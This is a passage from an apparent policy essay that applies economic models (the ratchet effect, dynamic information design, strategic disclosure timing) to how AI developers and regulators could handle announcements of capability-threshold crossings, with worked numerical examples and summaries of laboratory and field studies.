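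The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The finding is exploratory and fragile, and a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

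The groups also differed only in the level of risk, so the experiment can't show whether hiding players' progress would have made them safer. But players copied caution as well as haste, and were more likely to switch to safe development after an opponent had played safe. If companies behave at all like this, hiding everything would also stop them from copying each other's caution.

### Who should see what

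A developer or government can choose to share the speed of AI progress with observers whose response would probably reduce the danger, provided those observers can keep the information from anyone whose response would increase it.

| Observer | Share the speed? | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Rival with no agreement to slow down | No, unless the lead is clearly out of reach | At most a public warning about a specific danger |
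| Rival in a pacing agreement | Only as far as needed to verify the agreement | An inspector's prompt finding on whether the developer kept to the limit |
| Defenders | Only what they need for planning | A confidential warning and a range of dates for the next crossing |
| Public and independent analysts | No more than rivals may know | Figures for the industry as a whole |
| Regulator | Yes | Confidential crossing dates, including those of unreleased models |

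The exception for a lead that is out of reach is risky when the rival is a state. A firm that can't win a patent may move on to another project, but a government that can't catch up could instead sabotage or destroy its rival's data centres. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals for international cooperation that rely on the threat of such attacks. Showing such a government that it has lost could be more dangerous than leaving it uncertain.

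A partner in a pacing agreement usually needs only a yes-or-no finding, though the inspector needs to see much more. If the limit is one doubling every six months and the developer is complying, the partner learns that the developer is no faster than it promised, but not whether its doubling time is seven months or seventeen.

Informing the public is the hardest case, because publishing a figure also gives it to rivals. Publishing only an average across companies would hide some of the detail. If three developers reported their speeds to an agency that published the mean, each could use its own speed to work out the average of the other two, but not which of them was faster. However, outsiders couldn't check any company's figure, which would strengthen Karpf's concern about leaving the industry to police itself. It is therefore important that whoever receives the confidential figures is independent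 of the companies.

A regulator has the best claim to the full record, because its information about a fast developer's capabilities can be out of date before it acts. But the regulator can also respond to evidence of fast progress by demanding more of the developer, which gives the developer a reason to look slower than it is.

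## Allowing for the ratchet effect

The *ratchet effect* is economists' term for people holding back now because a good result would raise what others demand of them later. Economists first studied it in centrally planned economies, where a factory that beat its quota one year could expect a higher quota the next. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. Managers had to weigh this year's bonus against harder targets later, so factories often produced less than they could have.

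*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive. A developer that announces a capability late is doing much the same thing, since the capability already exists.

### Why a regulator can't cleanly separate fast from slow

In Weitzman's model, the factory knows in advance the formula the planner will use to revise targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought it more realistic that planners decide what to demand after they see the results. In their main model, a firm produces for two periods, and only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. If a productive firm reveals itself in the first period, the planner sets terms for the second that leave it no surplus. If it produces only as much as an unproductive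 firm would, it earns less now but keeps some surplus later. The firm hides its productivity when the discounted later gain exceeds the immediate loss.

Laffont and Tirole allow for a continuous range of efficiency instead of two types. In their model, a regulator pays a firm for a project in each of two periods, sees what the project cost, and can't commit in the first period to the terms of the second. They prove that no first-period payment scheme can get every type of firm to reveal how efficient it is.

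The proof compares firms that are almost identical. A firm that acts as if it were very slightly less efficient loses almost nothing in the first period, because small departures from its best choice barely matter. But it gains noticeably in the second, because the regulator sets the terms for a less efficient firm. In the five-threshold example, the developer could make its doubling time look like 3.1 months instead of 3 by announcing a crossing six days late.

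If the reward for good performance is large enough to stop firms from understating their efficiency, slightly less efficient firms will overstate theirs, take the money and quit before the second period. A slow AI developer could similarly declare a threshold as a precaution, collect the reward for promptness, and later report that further tests had cleared the model.

The theorem rules out only complete separation. A regulator may still be able to sort firms into broad groups, and if there are only a few types, it may be able to tell them all apart, though possibly at a high cost. The worst case is when the regulator already knows a firm's efficiency fairly well. Its best simple scheme is then to set one cost target for every firm, and it learns nothing from first-period results. AI regulators already have a fairly good idea of developers' speed from benchmarks, so they might learn little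 more from announcement dates if they also used those dates to set obligations.

### A two-period example

Suppose that announcing on time is worth 3 to a fast developer, because it keeps a promise and earns credit for openness. If the regulator concludes that the developer is fast, new obligations will cost it 5 in the next period. The developer gives next period's costs 80 percent of the weight of today's (a *discount factor* of 0.8), so looking fast costs it 4 in today's terms. Since 4 is more than 3, it waits long enough to pass for a slow developer. (The numbers are invented, and none of the papers applies its model to AI announcements.)

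The developer would announce on time if the reward rose above 4, the cost of the obligations fell below 3.75, or the discount factor fell below 0.6. A start-up that might run out of money within a year could have a discount factor that low, but a government with a long-term AI programme probably wouldn't.

So far the regulator has assumed that every late announcer is slow. A more sceptical regulator would realise that some fast developers wait. Suppose half of all developers are fast, and the cost of the new obligations is proportional to the probability the regulator assigns to the developer being fast. If every fast developer waited, a late announcement would leave that probability at 50 percent. Waiting would then save only 2.5, or 2 after discounting, and fast developers would do better to announce on time. But if they all announced on time, the regulator would assume any late announcer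 was slow, and waiting would save the full 4.

The two choices are equally good when a third of the fast developers wait. A late announcer then has a 25 percent chance of being fast, and waiting saves 3.75, or exactly 3 after discounting. All the fast developers would wait if the reward were less than 2, and none would if it were more than 4. Freixas and colleagues find the same three outcomes in their model, where all, some, or none of the productive firms hide.

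In the middle case, the regulator can't correct for waiting by subtracting a standard delay from every date. Some late announcements come from slow developers and others from fast ones that waited, and the regulator can't tell them apart by date.

### How steady progress can look like acceleration

With a series of thresholds, a developer has the most reason to delay its announcements near the beginning. Suppose that, in the five-threshold example with the same discount factor, looking fast brings stricter obligations that lose the developer 5 in every remaining period. If it reveals its speed when it announces threshold 2, it faces three more periods of these obligations, for a total discounted loss of 9.8. At threshold 3 the loss is 7.2, at threshold 4 it is 4, and at threshold 5 it is zero because the series is over. The first announcement doesn't reveal the developer's speed, because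 it doesn't complete an interval.

If a developer announced threshold 2 three months late, it has to announce threshold 3 more than three months late to make the next interval look longer than it was too, because equal lags cancel out.

The table shows what could happen if the developer crossed a threshold exactly every six months. The lags are invented, but they follow this pattern.

| Threshold | Crossing date | Announcement date | Reporting lag | Interval between announcements | Apparent doubling time |
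|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 0 | Month 0 | None | | |
| 2 | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 4 | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| 5 | Month 24 | Month 24 | None | 3 months | 1.5 months |

The developer's true doubling time is three months throughout, but its speed appears to triple. The early intervals are too long because the developer's delay is growing, and the last two are too short because the delay is shrinking. An observer who compared the first two intervals with the last two would conclude that the developer's speed had doubled. With the volatility assumed earlier, the increase is 1.9 times its standard error, which is almost statistically significant.

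The average over the whole record is still correct, because the first and last announcements are on time. An average taken partway through makes progress look too slow. After threshold 3, for example, the observer would calculate a doubling time of four months. At the end of the record, a forecast based on the latest interval would be too fast, predicting another crossing in three months instead of six. A regulator could then impose emergency measures in response to an apparent acceleration that occurred only because a developer had stopped hiding its progress.

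An inspector with the test results and their dates could easily see that the reporting lags had shrunk. Everyone else has to rely on outside benchmark scores. If those rose steadily while the intervals between announcements fell from nine months to three, the apparent acceleration is probably not real. Inspectors can't remove the problem entirely, because a developer that expects them to read its test results can delay the test.

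Real acceleration also produces slow early intervals, so they aren't proof of hiding either. Researchers who study managers' targets have had similar trouble. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that tests used in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where there is none.

### Whether people really hold back

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory labour market. Workers had high or low ability and chose how much to produce, and firms could charge them more in the second period if they seemed to have high ability. Many high-ability workers kept their output low in the first period to avoid the higher charge. The effect nearly disappeared when the experimenters introduced competition, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers.

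Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had people do real work instead of choosing an output level. Participants stuffed fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods, starting at 20 cents per envelope. A baseline group of 42 people earned that rate throughout. They averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period, and 24 percent finished 29 or fewer. Another 45 people knew that if they finished more than 29 in the first period, their pay would drop to 10 cents per envelope in the second. They averaged 29.4 in the first period, and 71 percent finished 29 or fewer.

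Even the fastest participants earned more by stopping early. Someone who could finish 54 envelopes in the first period and 63 in the second would earn $17.10 by working at full speed, but $18.40 by stopping at 29 in the first period. The experiment shows that people hold back when the rule is simple and the penalty is certain. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri (1998) that found little sign of a ratchet effect. The participants who set the quotas in that experiment seldom raised them after seeing high output, so producing more carried less risk.

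Field evidence is mixed. Cardella and Depew also summarise a study by Bellemare and Shearer (2015) at a tree-planting firm, where workers slowed down in a trial period when low output could get them a higher rate per tree. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, report a much larger trial at a warehouse company, which randomised how it set targets for 1,294 new workers. For three weeks, workers in the treatment group knew that their own speed would count for half of their next target, which gave them a reason to slow down. A model of fully rational workers predicted that their output would fall by at least 5.5 percent, but it fell by only 0.1 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a second trial, which lasted ten months and set targets for groups, output fell by 1 percent.

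Online follow-up experiments suggested that most workers hadn't noticed the incentive. When the researchers simplified the scheme, workers held back more, and the share who mentioned the effect on future pay when describing the best strategy rose from 19 to 44 percent.

AI companies employ lawyers and policy staff to notice this kind of thing, so they are probably more like the well-informed participants. However, the link between announcement dates and future obligations is still vague. Most current safeguards depend on which threshold a model has crossed, not on how quickly it got there. A company may delay an announcement to put off those safeguards, but that is ordinary delay, because the intervals between its past announcements don't affect its obligations. The ratchet effect would matter more under a law that tied obligations to speed. For example, Amodei's proposed waiting period could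 create such a tie if the agency in charge lengthened the wait for companies that seemed to be moving fast.

### Removing the reason to wait

A regulator could promise not to use past intervals when it sets new obligations. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator that can bind itself offers the same terms in both periods, whatever it learns in the first period, and the ratchet effect disappears. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner never loses by being able to commit, since it could always commit to what it would have done anyway.

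The promise is hard to believe because a government usually can't bind its successors, and it may later learn something that makes the promise look foolish. The second problem is especially serious for AI. If a regulator learned that a developer's capability was doubling every three months, it would find it hard to defend rules that ignored this.

Even a weak promise could help if the stakes are small. In the two-period example, the developer would announce on time if it thought the regulator was at least 25 percent likely to keep its word, because that would reduce the expected loss from looking fast from 4 to 3. At threshold 2 in the longer series, where the loss is 9.8, the likelihood would have to be about 70 percent. Limited promises may also work. Laffont and Tirole cite a model by Baron and Besanko (1987) in which the regulator may change the terms but must treat the firm fairly, and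 firms can then reveal how efficient they are.

Another remedy is to base obligations on the speed of the whole industry. If a regulator averaged the speeds of three developers, each one's own speed would count for only a third of the average. Looking fast would then reduce a developer's payoff by about 1.3 in the two-period example, well below the reward of 3 for announcing on time.

Cardella and Depew tested a version of this. They put people in groups of seven and cut everyone's pay only if at least four members finished more than 29 envelopes. Participants averaged 33.5, close to the baseline of 34.6, because each could hope that others would hold back. But when the groups could talk in private for three minutes first, the average fell to 31.7 and 53 percent stopped at or below 29. Their agreements weren't binding, and nobody could see who had kept to them. There are few leading AI developers,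 and they could probably reach a similar understanding.

An industry-wide standard also puts the same obligations on slow developers as on fast ones. If the regulator instead imposed stricter rules on the fastest developer, each developer would have a new reason to look slower than the others. Either way, the regulator would need thresholds that are comparable across companies, and the current ones aren't.

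The simplest remedy is to fix obligations by the calendar. If every developer above a certain size had to meet a stricter security standard each January, announcing a crossing in March instead of June wouldn't affect its obligations. The warehouse trial offers some support for fixed targets. Before it began, the company had introduced bonuses based on targets that didn't adjust to each worker's speed, and output rose by about 12.5 percent. But that increase is relative to an hourly wage with no bonus, so it doesn't show that fixed targets work better than adjustable ones.

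The company wanted to adjust its targets because the work kept changing, and an AI regulator would have the same problem. Suppose a law tightened obligations on the assumption that capability doubles every six months. After two years, a developer whose capability doubled every three months would have had four extra doublings, putting it at 16 times the assumed level.

A legislature would eventually have to revise such a calendar, and the developer would again have a reason to delay its announcements as the revision approached. In the two-period example, a developer that looks fast loses 2.6 in today's terms if the new obligations are three periods away, 3.2 if they are two away and 4 if they are one away. The developer would therefore announce on time until the last two periods before the revision and then start to delay, which would look like a slowdown. It would have less reason to delay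 if its earlier, punctual announcements had already shown how fast it was.

### When a developer wants to look fast

In these models, a reputation for ability only brings a firm harder terms. But AI companies compete for investors, customers and researchers, who often prefer the company moving fastest. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge this limit when they compare their model with one by Holmström, in which a competitive market sets pay according to past performance. Agents in Holmström's model try to prove that they are able, while agents in Laffont and Tirole's may try to prove that they are not.

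A modest benefit from looking fast is enough to change the result of the two-period example. If looking fast adds obligations that set the developer back 5 but brings in 1.25 in investment and recruitment, the net loss is 3.75, or 3 after discounting, and the developer no longer gains by waiting. If the benefit is more than 5, the developer would make sacrifices to look fast, and might announce a threshold before it was sure it had crossed it.

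A company might also want different audiences to believe different things. It could tell investors privately that progress is rapid while crossing its public thresholds without drawing attention to it. This would be harder for a publicly traded company, since securities law limits what it can tell only some investors.

AI developers also lose less by hiding progress than the firms in the models do. A factory has to produce less to look unproductive, so it loses income. A developer can keep training at full speed, use the new model internally and delay only the announcement. Cardella and Depew found that people who held back in the first period were also less productive in the second, probably because they had practised less. A developer that delayed only its announcements would not lose that practice.

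On the other hand, the firm in these models knows how productive it is, but an AI developer may not know its own speed. A developer that hasn't tested an AI system can't be hiding the result, so an observer who assumed that every late announcement was strategic would overcorrect. The models also assume that productivity stays the same or nearly the same from one period to the next. If AI progress speeds up and slows down unpredictably, past intervals are less useful for predicting future progress, so a regulator has less reason to act on them and a developer has less reason to disguise them.

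The ratchet effect is therefore likely to be strongest in a government programme that reports to treaty partners. Such a programme doesn't depend on investors, it expects to last a long time, and its partners may demand tighter limits if it seems to be progressing quickly. An observer shouldn't assume that a private company raising money announces its thresholds late.

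## Delaying announcements by a rule fixed in advance

A developer that delays each announcement as it sees fit leaves observers to guess why, and changing delays can make steady progress look like acceleration. The developer could instead publish a rule before it crosses any threshold, such as "we will announce every crossing three months after it happens". Economists who study *dynamic information design* ask what a sender should tell an audience, and when, if the sender can commit to such a rule in advance and the audience knows the rule.

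None of the economists below had capability thresholds in mind, so the figures for thresholds are new calculations from their formulas.

### How long a delay can hold off a reaction

In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) imagines a worker who stops to check email as soon as she thinks a message is probably waiting. Someone who wants her to keep working decides when the beep for new mail sounds.

Put a capability threshold in place of the email. A crossing arrives at a constant rate L, so every month without one is followed by another month with the same chance. The observer reacts, perhaps by bringing an investment forward, once it thinks the probability of a crossing is higher than p. The developer wants that reaction to come as late as possible. If the developer never says anything, the observer's probability after a time t is 1 − e^(−Lt), which reaches p when

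t = −ln(1 − p) / L

If L is one crossing a year and p is one half, this takes 8.3 months. Other rules do better or worse:

| Rule | Average time until the observer reacts |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | 8.3 months |
| Announce the crossing at once | 12 months |
| Announce at once with a 92 percent chance, otherwise never | 12.7 months |
| Announce 6 months late | 18 months |
| Announce 8.3 months late | 20.3 months |
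| Announce 9 months late | 8.3 months |

Never announcing does badly because the observer stops expecting an announcement and acts on its own estimate. Announcing at once does better because silence then means the threshold has not been crossed. The 8.3-month delay combines the advantages of both. The threshold is crossed after 12 months on average, the announcement follows 8.3 months later, and the observer has no reason to act until then.

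Suppose ten months have passed without an announcement. Under the rule, the observer knows that the developer had not crossed the threshold by month 1.7, which was 8.3 months ago. The observer has learned nothing about the time since then, and the chance of a crossing in any 8.3 months is exactly one half. At month 15, the same reasoning applies to the 8.3 months since month 6.7. The observer's probability that the developer has crossed the threshold therefore rises to one half during the first 8.3 months and stays there until the announcement. It stays constant because the passing time raises it by about 4.2 percentage points a month and the continued silence lowers it by the same amount.

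Ely proves that no other rule holds off the reaction for longer. But the best delay, 8.3 months, is also the longest that works. If the developer waits nine months, the observer's probability passes one half before the first announcement could come, and the observer reacts after 8.3 months whatever has happened. A developer that is unsure of p should therefore choose a shorter delay, since a six-month delay brings the reaction forward by only 2.3 months, while overshooting brings it forward by 12.

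In *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2018) independently studied a similar problem, in which an adviser earns a fee whenever a client invests. Under a simple policy they call *greedy*, the adviser says nothing while the client is willing to invest, and otherwise reveals the least that will keep the client investing as often as possible. They prove this policy is best for the adviser when the hidden situation has two possible states, but give a counterexample with more than two.

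### When the observer can see a crossing coming

Ely's delay is long because a constant rate makes crossings impossible to anticipate. A developer that makes fairly steady progress is easier to predict. In the five-threshold example, an observer who knows the developer's speed expects each crossing about six months after the last. Without any announcements, the observer would think after 5.6 months that a crossing had probably happened.

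If the developer announces the crossing at once, the observer reacts after six months on average. If the developer delays just enough to keep the observer's probability from rising above one half, the observer reacts after 7.7 months on average. That is a gain of 1.7 months, or 28 percent, compared with a gain of 8.3 months, or 69 percent, in Ely's case.

The delay also has to get shorter the longer the observer has waited. It is 2.1 months for a crossing four months after the last one, but only 1.3 months for a crossing eight months after. By month eight the next threshold is so close that even a short silence makes the observer suspicious.

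An online appendix by Ely (2016) describes another case in which the best delay shrinks. The worker in it checks only when two emails are probably waiting. With one crossing a year and p of one half, the delay would start at 20.1 months and fall towards 8.3. An observer who has waited a long time is almost sure that the first crossing has happened. Only the second is then in doubt, so the problem gradually turns into the original one.

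*Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) finds a shrinking delay for a different reason. The sender watches a quantity that moves randomly, much like capability in the five-threshold example, and reports its past values. The receiver wants its actions to match the current value, while the sender wants them somewhat higher. The sender can't pay the receiver to choose higher actions, so it offers future reports as the reward. It reports old values at first, gradually shortens the delay, and eventually reports everything immediately. Throughout, it threatens to end the reports if the receiver stops cooperating. There is no delay even at the start if the sender wants only a small concession or if the quantity is volatile enough to make reports very valuable.

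A state that reports to treaty partners could use its reports in this way, offering faster reporting in return for a looser limit. Its partners would then learn more about its level over time, so this approach would not suit a developer that wants lasting secrecy.

In another of Ely's examples, the worker is more productive when certain that there is no email than when only hoping there is none. The best rule then starts with occasional alerts, some of them false, followed by silence and then the usual delayed beeps. A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a crossing is a little like one of those early alerts, because it raises the probability an observer assigns to a crossing without making the observer certain.

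### Whether the developer would keep to the rule

Once a developer has crossed the threshold and waited 8.3 months, announcing triggers the reaction the developer wanted to avoid, so it would rather stay silent if nothing bound it to its rule. An observer who expected this would learn nothing from silence and would react after 8.3 months. In Ely's case, being believed therefore gains the developer 12 months.

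Some situations require a stronger promise than others. Renault and colleagues require only that the client knows in each round which rule the adviser is using. That is weaker than a promise covering many years, but a developer would still need a way to show that its silence followed the rule.

In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) examine promises about the future more closely. One of their examples is a drug company and the US regulator that may order a recall. Neither side knows yet whether the drug is harmful, and a public indicator of risk rises and falls. The company can test the drug but can't hide the results, and it wants to keep the drug on the market longer than the regulator does.

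If the company can bind itself, its best plan is to do nothing until the public indicator reaches a set level, and then to find out and publish everything. The regulator is willing to wait because a full answer is valuable. If the company can't bind itself and the two sides disagree strongly, this plan fails. Once the indicator reached the set level, the company would prefer a weaker test that reassured the regulator just enough to hold off a bit longer. The regulator foresees this and won't wait for the promised answer. The company instead releases small amounts of information whenever the regulator is about to act, which Orlov and colleagues call "pipetting", and the regulator is no better off than if it had heard nothing.

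When the disagreement is small, the promise of full disclosure is credible on its own, because both sides will want the facts once the indicator is high enough. A company that wants the other side to act early is in the weakest position. In equilibrium it reveals everything at once, because the other side knows the company will be tempted to release news and can wait for it. The company can do worse than if it had no way to provide information. For the same reason, a developer trying to persuade investors to commit money soon would probably find it hard to keep to a published delay.

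Orlov and colleagues suggest that drug companies can make their promises more credible by handing trials to outside research organizations. Their model predicts that outsourced trials are more informative on average than in-house ones, but come much later. An AI developer could similarly give its test results to an outside evaluator contracted to publish them after three months.

*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2026) cites a more encouraging result that, in a broad class of problems where someone must choose when to stop waiting and act, a sender can achieve its best outcome without committing in advance to what it will disclose later. However, those problems assume that the hidden fact never changes and that the audience has no other source of news, whereas a developer's capability does change and observers can follow benchmarks.

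The audience also has to accept the delay. In *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022), a start-up proposes to an investor how it will report on a two-stage project. If the project looks attractive, the start-up can delay announcing that it has finished, perhaps by saying the data need rechecking. If the project looks less attractive, the investor won't fund it on those terms, so the start-up has to report completion immediately and also admit, on a fixed date, if it has not reached the first milestone. A treaty partner that saw little benefit in an agreement could likewise insist on prompt reports.

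Delay also harms people outside the bargain. *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (Knoepfle and Salmi, 2024) studies people deciding when to adopt a new technology whose safety or quality is uncertain. Each would like to wait and learn from the experience of those who adopt first. A planner who wants the best overall result holds good news back until a fixed date, which gives people less reason to wait. The planner releases bad news immediately because it changes whether people should adopt at all, while good news mostly changes how soon they should.

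Their model has no rivals who might speed up, so it doesn't show that a developer should announce every crossing immediately. But news that an AI model has crossed a dangerous cybersecurity threshold does change what a company running vulnerable software should do. A public delay is easier to justify if such companies receive a confidential warning when it begins.

### What a delay does to the estimated speed

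All these models assume that the audience already knows how quickly events tend to happen. Ely's worker knows the average rate at which email arrives, Ball's receiver knows the trend and volatility of the hidden quantity, and Senkov's investor knows how fast the start-up completes stages on average. In *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing* (Budkuley and Choudhari, 2026), a hedge fund tries to hide the date an asset failed from a rating agency, but both know the probability of failure on each date. The senders in these models can hide whether something has happened, but they have no need to hide how often it happens.

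If the aim is to hide a developer's speed, a delay tailored to that developer could reveal it. With p at one half, Ely's formula sets the delay at 69 percent of the average wait for a crossing. An observer who saw a developer adopt a 4.2-month delay could divide by 0.69 and conclude that it crossed a threshold every six months. A regulator could prevent this by giving every developer the same delay, but no single delay would suit them all. A developer that crossed a threshold every six months and had to wait 8.3 months would often cross the next one before it announced the previous one.

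As with the delays from waiting for a product release, only the first and last ones affect the average speed:

time between first and last announcements = time between first and last crossings + last delay − first delay

A rule can therefore hide a developer's average speed only if observers are unsure how much longer or shorter the last delay was than the first.

Under a constant delay, the difference is zero. If the developer in the five-threshold example announces every crossing three months late, the estimated doubling time is still three months, with the same 18 percent error in the rate. The delay does hide some of the developer's current capability, which is on average one doubling above the threshold by the time of the announcement. A developer whose capability doubled once a year would gain only a quarter of a doubling in three months, so a fixed delay hides more for faster developers.

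A constant delay also means that outsiders see changes in speed later. Suppose the developer's doubling time falls to six weeks as soon as it crosses threshold 5. It crosses threshold 6 three months later but doesn't announce this for another three months, when it is already crossing threshold 7. A rival then learns of the acceleration after four doublings, rather than after two at most if the announcement had been prompt.

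With a fixed delay, an observer can learn as much from a lack of announcements as before, but learns it later. If the delay is three months and a year passes after the announcement of threshold 5 without another announcement, the observer knows that the developer went at least a year without crossing another threshold, but that year ended three months ago.

Random delays change the intervals between announcements. If the developer draws a separate delay for each threshold, anywhere from zero to about seven months, the delays have a standard deviation of two months. Over 24 months, this raises the error in the estimated rate from about 18 to 22 percent. An observer who made the best use of the intermediate dates could reduce this to about 21 percent.

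The effect is small because random progress makes the length of the record uncertain by about 4.4 months, and the two delays that matter make it uncertain by 2.8. The squares of errors from separate sources add, so the total uncertainty is 5.2 months. As the record gets longer, random progress creates more uncertainty, but the delays don't. Over 48 months, random delays raise the error only from 13 to 14 percent.

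The delays would need a standard deviation of 5.4 months to double the error over 24 months. If every length from zero to some maximum were equally likely, the maximum would be almost 19 months and the average more than nine. Announcements would often come out in the wrong order, and a developer that announced threshold 4 before threshold 3 would reveal that it had crossed both.

Random delays hide recent changes better. Delays with a standard deviation of two months increase the error from 37 to 60 percent when speed is measured from a single six-month interval.

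### Delays that get longer

A developer could also make each delay longer than the one before. If it announced threshold 1 immediately, threshold 2 a month late, threshold 3 two months late and so on, every interval would look a month longer than it was. The record would span 28 months instead of 24, and the doubling time would appear to be 3.5 months instead of 3.

A developer that wanted to look much slower would need far longer delays. To make a three-month doubling time look like six months, it would have to lengthen the delay by six months with each threshold and announce threshold 5 two years late. By then its capability would have doubled eight times since crossing that threshold, to 256 times the threshold level. If the developer ever stopped lengthening the delays, its apparent speed would double.

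An observer who knows the rule can correct for all of this by subtracting the delays. If a published rule adds a month of delay with each threshold, the observer can still work out the average speed of progress but will know less and less about the current level.

The developer could instead publish the form of the rule and keep the amount secret. Suppose it privately picks a number between zero and six, with every value equally likely, and lengthens the delay by that many months at each new threshold. The observer knows the range but not the number. Because the secret number shifts every interval in the same direction, its effect does not average out as the effect of separate random delays would.

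| Rule | Error in the estimated rate over 24 months | Error over 48 months | Average delay at the last threshold of the 24-month record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 18% | 13% | None |
| Always three months | 18% | 13% | 3 months |
| Random, with a standard deviation of two months | 22% | 14% | 3.5 months |
| One month longer each time, published | 18% | 13% | 4 months |
| Longer each time by a secret amount | 34% | 32% | 12 months |

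Lengthening delays are the only ones in the table that continue to hide the average speed as the record grows, and only because of the secret. But after 24 months' worth of thresholds, the developer is announcing crossings a year late on average, and possibly two years late. After 48 months' worth, the average delay is two years. An announcement that late would be of little use to a regulator or anyone trying to fix software.

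Whether a developer should shorten or lengthen its delay depends on what it wants to hide. If it wants to hide from someone who knows its speed whether it has crossed the next threshold, it should usually shorten the delay as time passes. To hide the speed, it has to lengthen the delay by an amount that nobody can predict.

### What observers can still work out

An observer can partly recover even the doubling of capability that a constant delay hides. If the observer knows that the announcement came three months after the crossing, and has estimated a rate of one third of a doubling a month, it can add the missing doubling. Random variation in progress over those three months and the error in the estimated rate leave the result uncertain by about 0.55 doublings in either direction. With the same correction, the observer will expect the next crossing about three months after the announcement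 instead of six.

The developer can make its current capability harder to estimate by keeping the length of a constant delay secret. If observers know only that the delay is between zero and six months, the developer may have gained between zero and two doublings, on average, since the crossing. Observers can still measure its speed from the intervals between announcements. If the developer introduced a three-month delay after threshold 3 without saying so, the record would stretch to 27 months and the doubling time would appear to be 3.4 months, but an observer who learned of the change could correct the estimate immediately.

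A rule can delay announcements and still hide almost nothing. A developer might promise to stay one threshold behind, announcing threshold 3 only when it crosses threshold 4. The delay would adjust to the developer's speed, so the developer wouldn't need to publish a fixed length for it. But when the developer announced threshold 3, anyone who knew the rule would know it had just crossed threshold 4.

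If announcements give the dates on which thresholds were crossed, an observer can calculate the exact intervals between crossings, even if the delays were random. A developer that wants to hide its speed therefore has to leave out the dates, which makes it hard for others to check that it followed the delay rule.

Observers can also gather their own evidence. In Budkuley and Choudhari's model, the rating agency can pay for its own checks on the data, which lowers the hedge fund's maximum gain from hiding the failure. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing a developer's released models. These tests reveal little about unreleased models, but when a benchmark trend is already accurate to within about 20 percent, a developer has much less to gain from delaying announcements to hide its speed.

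If delays are random and secret, a developer could also announce when it was convenient and claim that it had drawn a long delay. To prevent this, an outside inspector could draw the delays in advance, keep them sealed and check each announcement against them. The public would see only the announcement dates, but if the list of delays leaked, observers could subtract the delays from those dates and work out when the developer had reached each threshold.

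## Leaving the announcement date to the developer

A developer that hasn't committed to a rule can see each test result before deciding whether and when to publish it. Its choice depends on what it wants observers to believe and on whether its evidence is timestamped.

Kolb and Zhou study a simple version of this choice. In their model, a state is either good or bad and can switch at random. At an unpredictable moment, a sender obtains one piece of proof of the state on that day, and can publish it at any later time or never. The sender always wants its audience to think the state is probably good now. For AI, "good" could mean either advanced or harmless, so this section calls proof *welcome* if it helps the sender's image and *unwelcome* if it hurts it. The worked figures below are new calculations from published formulas.

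### Evidence with a date on it

Suppose a developer wants observers to think it is ahead of its closest rival. Its periods ahead and behind each last a year on average, so observers initially put the chance that it is ahead at 50 percent. An outside evaluator will compare the two companies once, at a random time that is two years away on average, and will date its report.

If the report shows that the developer is ahead, the developer publishes it immediately. The developer gains nothing by waiting, because observers will see from the date how old the report is, and until it is published they will rate the developer lower than they would if they had read it.

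If the report shows that the developer is behind, the developer waits to publish it. The report becomes less damaging as it ages, because the lead may have changed hands. Meanwhile, observers become a little suspicious of silence, because a developer with good news would have published it. After about 14 months, publishing and staying silent are equally bad for the developer, because either would lead observers to put the chance that it is ahead today at 45 percent. After that, their estimate climbs back towards 50 percent if the developer publishes, but stays at 45 percent if it doesn't.

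Kolb and Zhou prove that this pattern is the only equilibrium when evidence carries a timestamp. The delay can depend on when the evidence arrived, but not on how patient the sender is. If observers had started out fairly sure that the developer was ahead, the developer would have held an early unwelcome report for longer than a late one.

### Evidence without a date

Without a timestamp, the sender can pass off old evidence that favors it as new. A developer that wants its progress to look slow could do this with an old test result showing that its models were still below a threshold.

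Suppose a developer will cross threshold 4 after two years on average, and observers are 95 percent sure it is still below the threshold. The developer gets its one test result after six months on average, and values a benefit a year from now at about 60 percent of the same benefit today. An undated clean result published on the first day would raise observers' confidence by only five percentage points. A few months later they will have more doubts, so the same result would raise their confidence more.

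With these values, which Kolb and Zhou use in one of their illustrations, the developer publishes nothing for the first seven months. From then until about month 22, it waits a random time before releasing any clean result it holds. After that, it publishes each clean result as soon as it gets one. Kolb and Zhou call the three phases stockpiling, purging and transparency. The release of old results has to be spread over time because, if observers expected them all on the same day, a developer that waited one more day would appear to have a result it had only just obtained.

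If observers had started between 50 and 75 percent sure, the developer would have skipped the stockpiling phase. If they had started below 50 percent, it would have published clean results immediately from the start, as it always does when the results are dated.

If the bad state can end and the sender is impatient, Kolb and Zhou find an equilibrium in which the sender discloses unwelcome evidence only on certain dates. The gaps between dates let the evidence age, which makes it less damaging when disclosed. In one illustration, where each state lasts a year on average, the dates are about five months apart. The model has only one sender with one piece of evidence, but if several developers followed the same calendar, they would make their admissions on the same day.

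### Why a developer that wants to look slow stays silent

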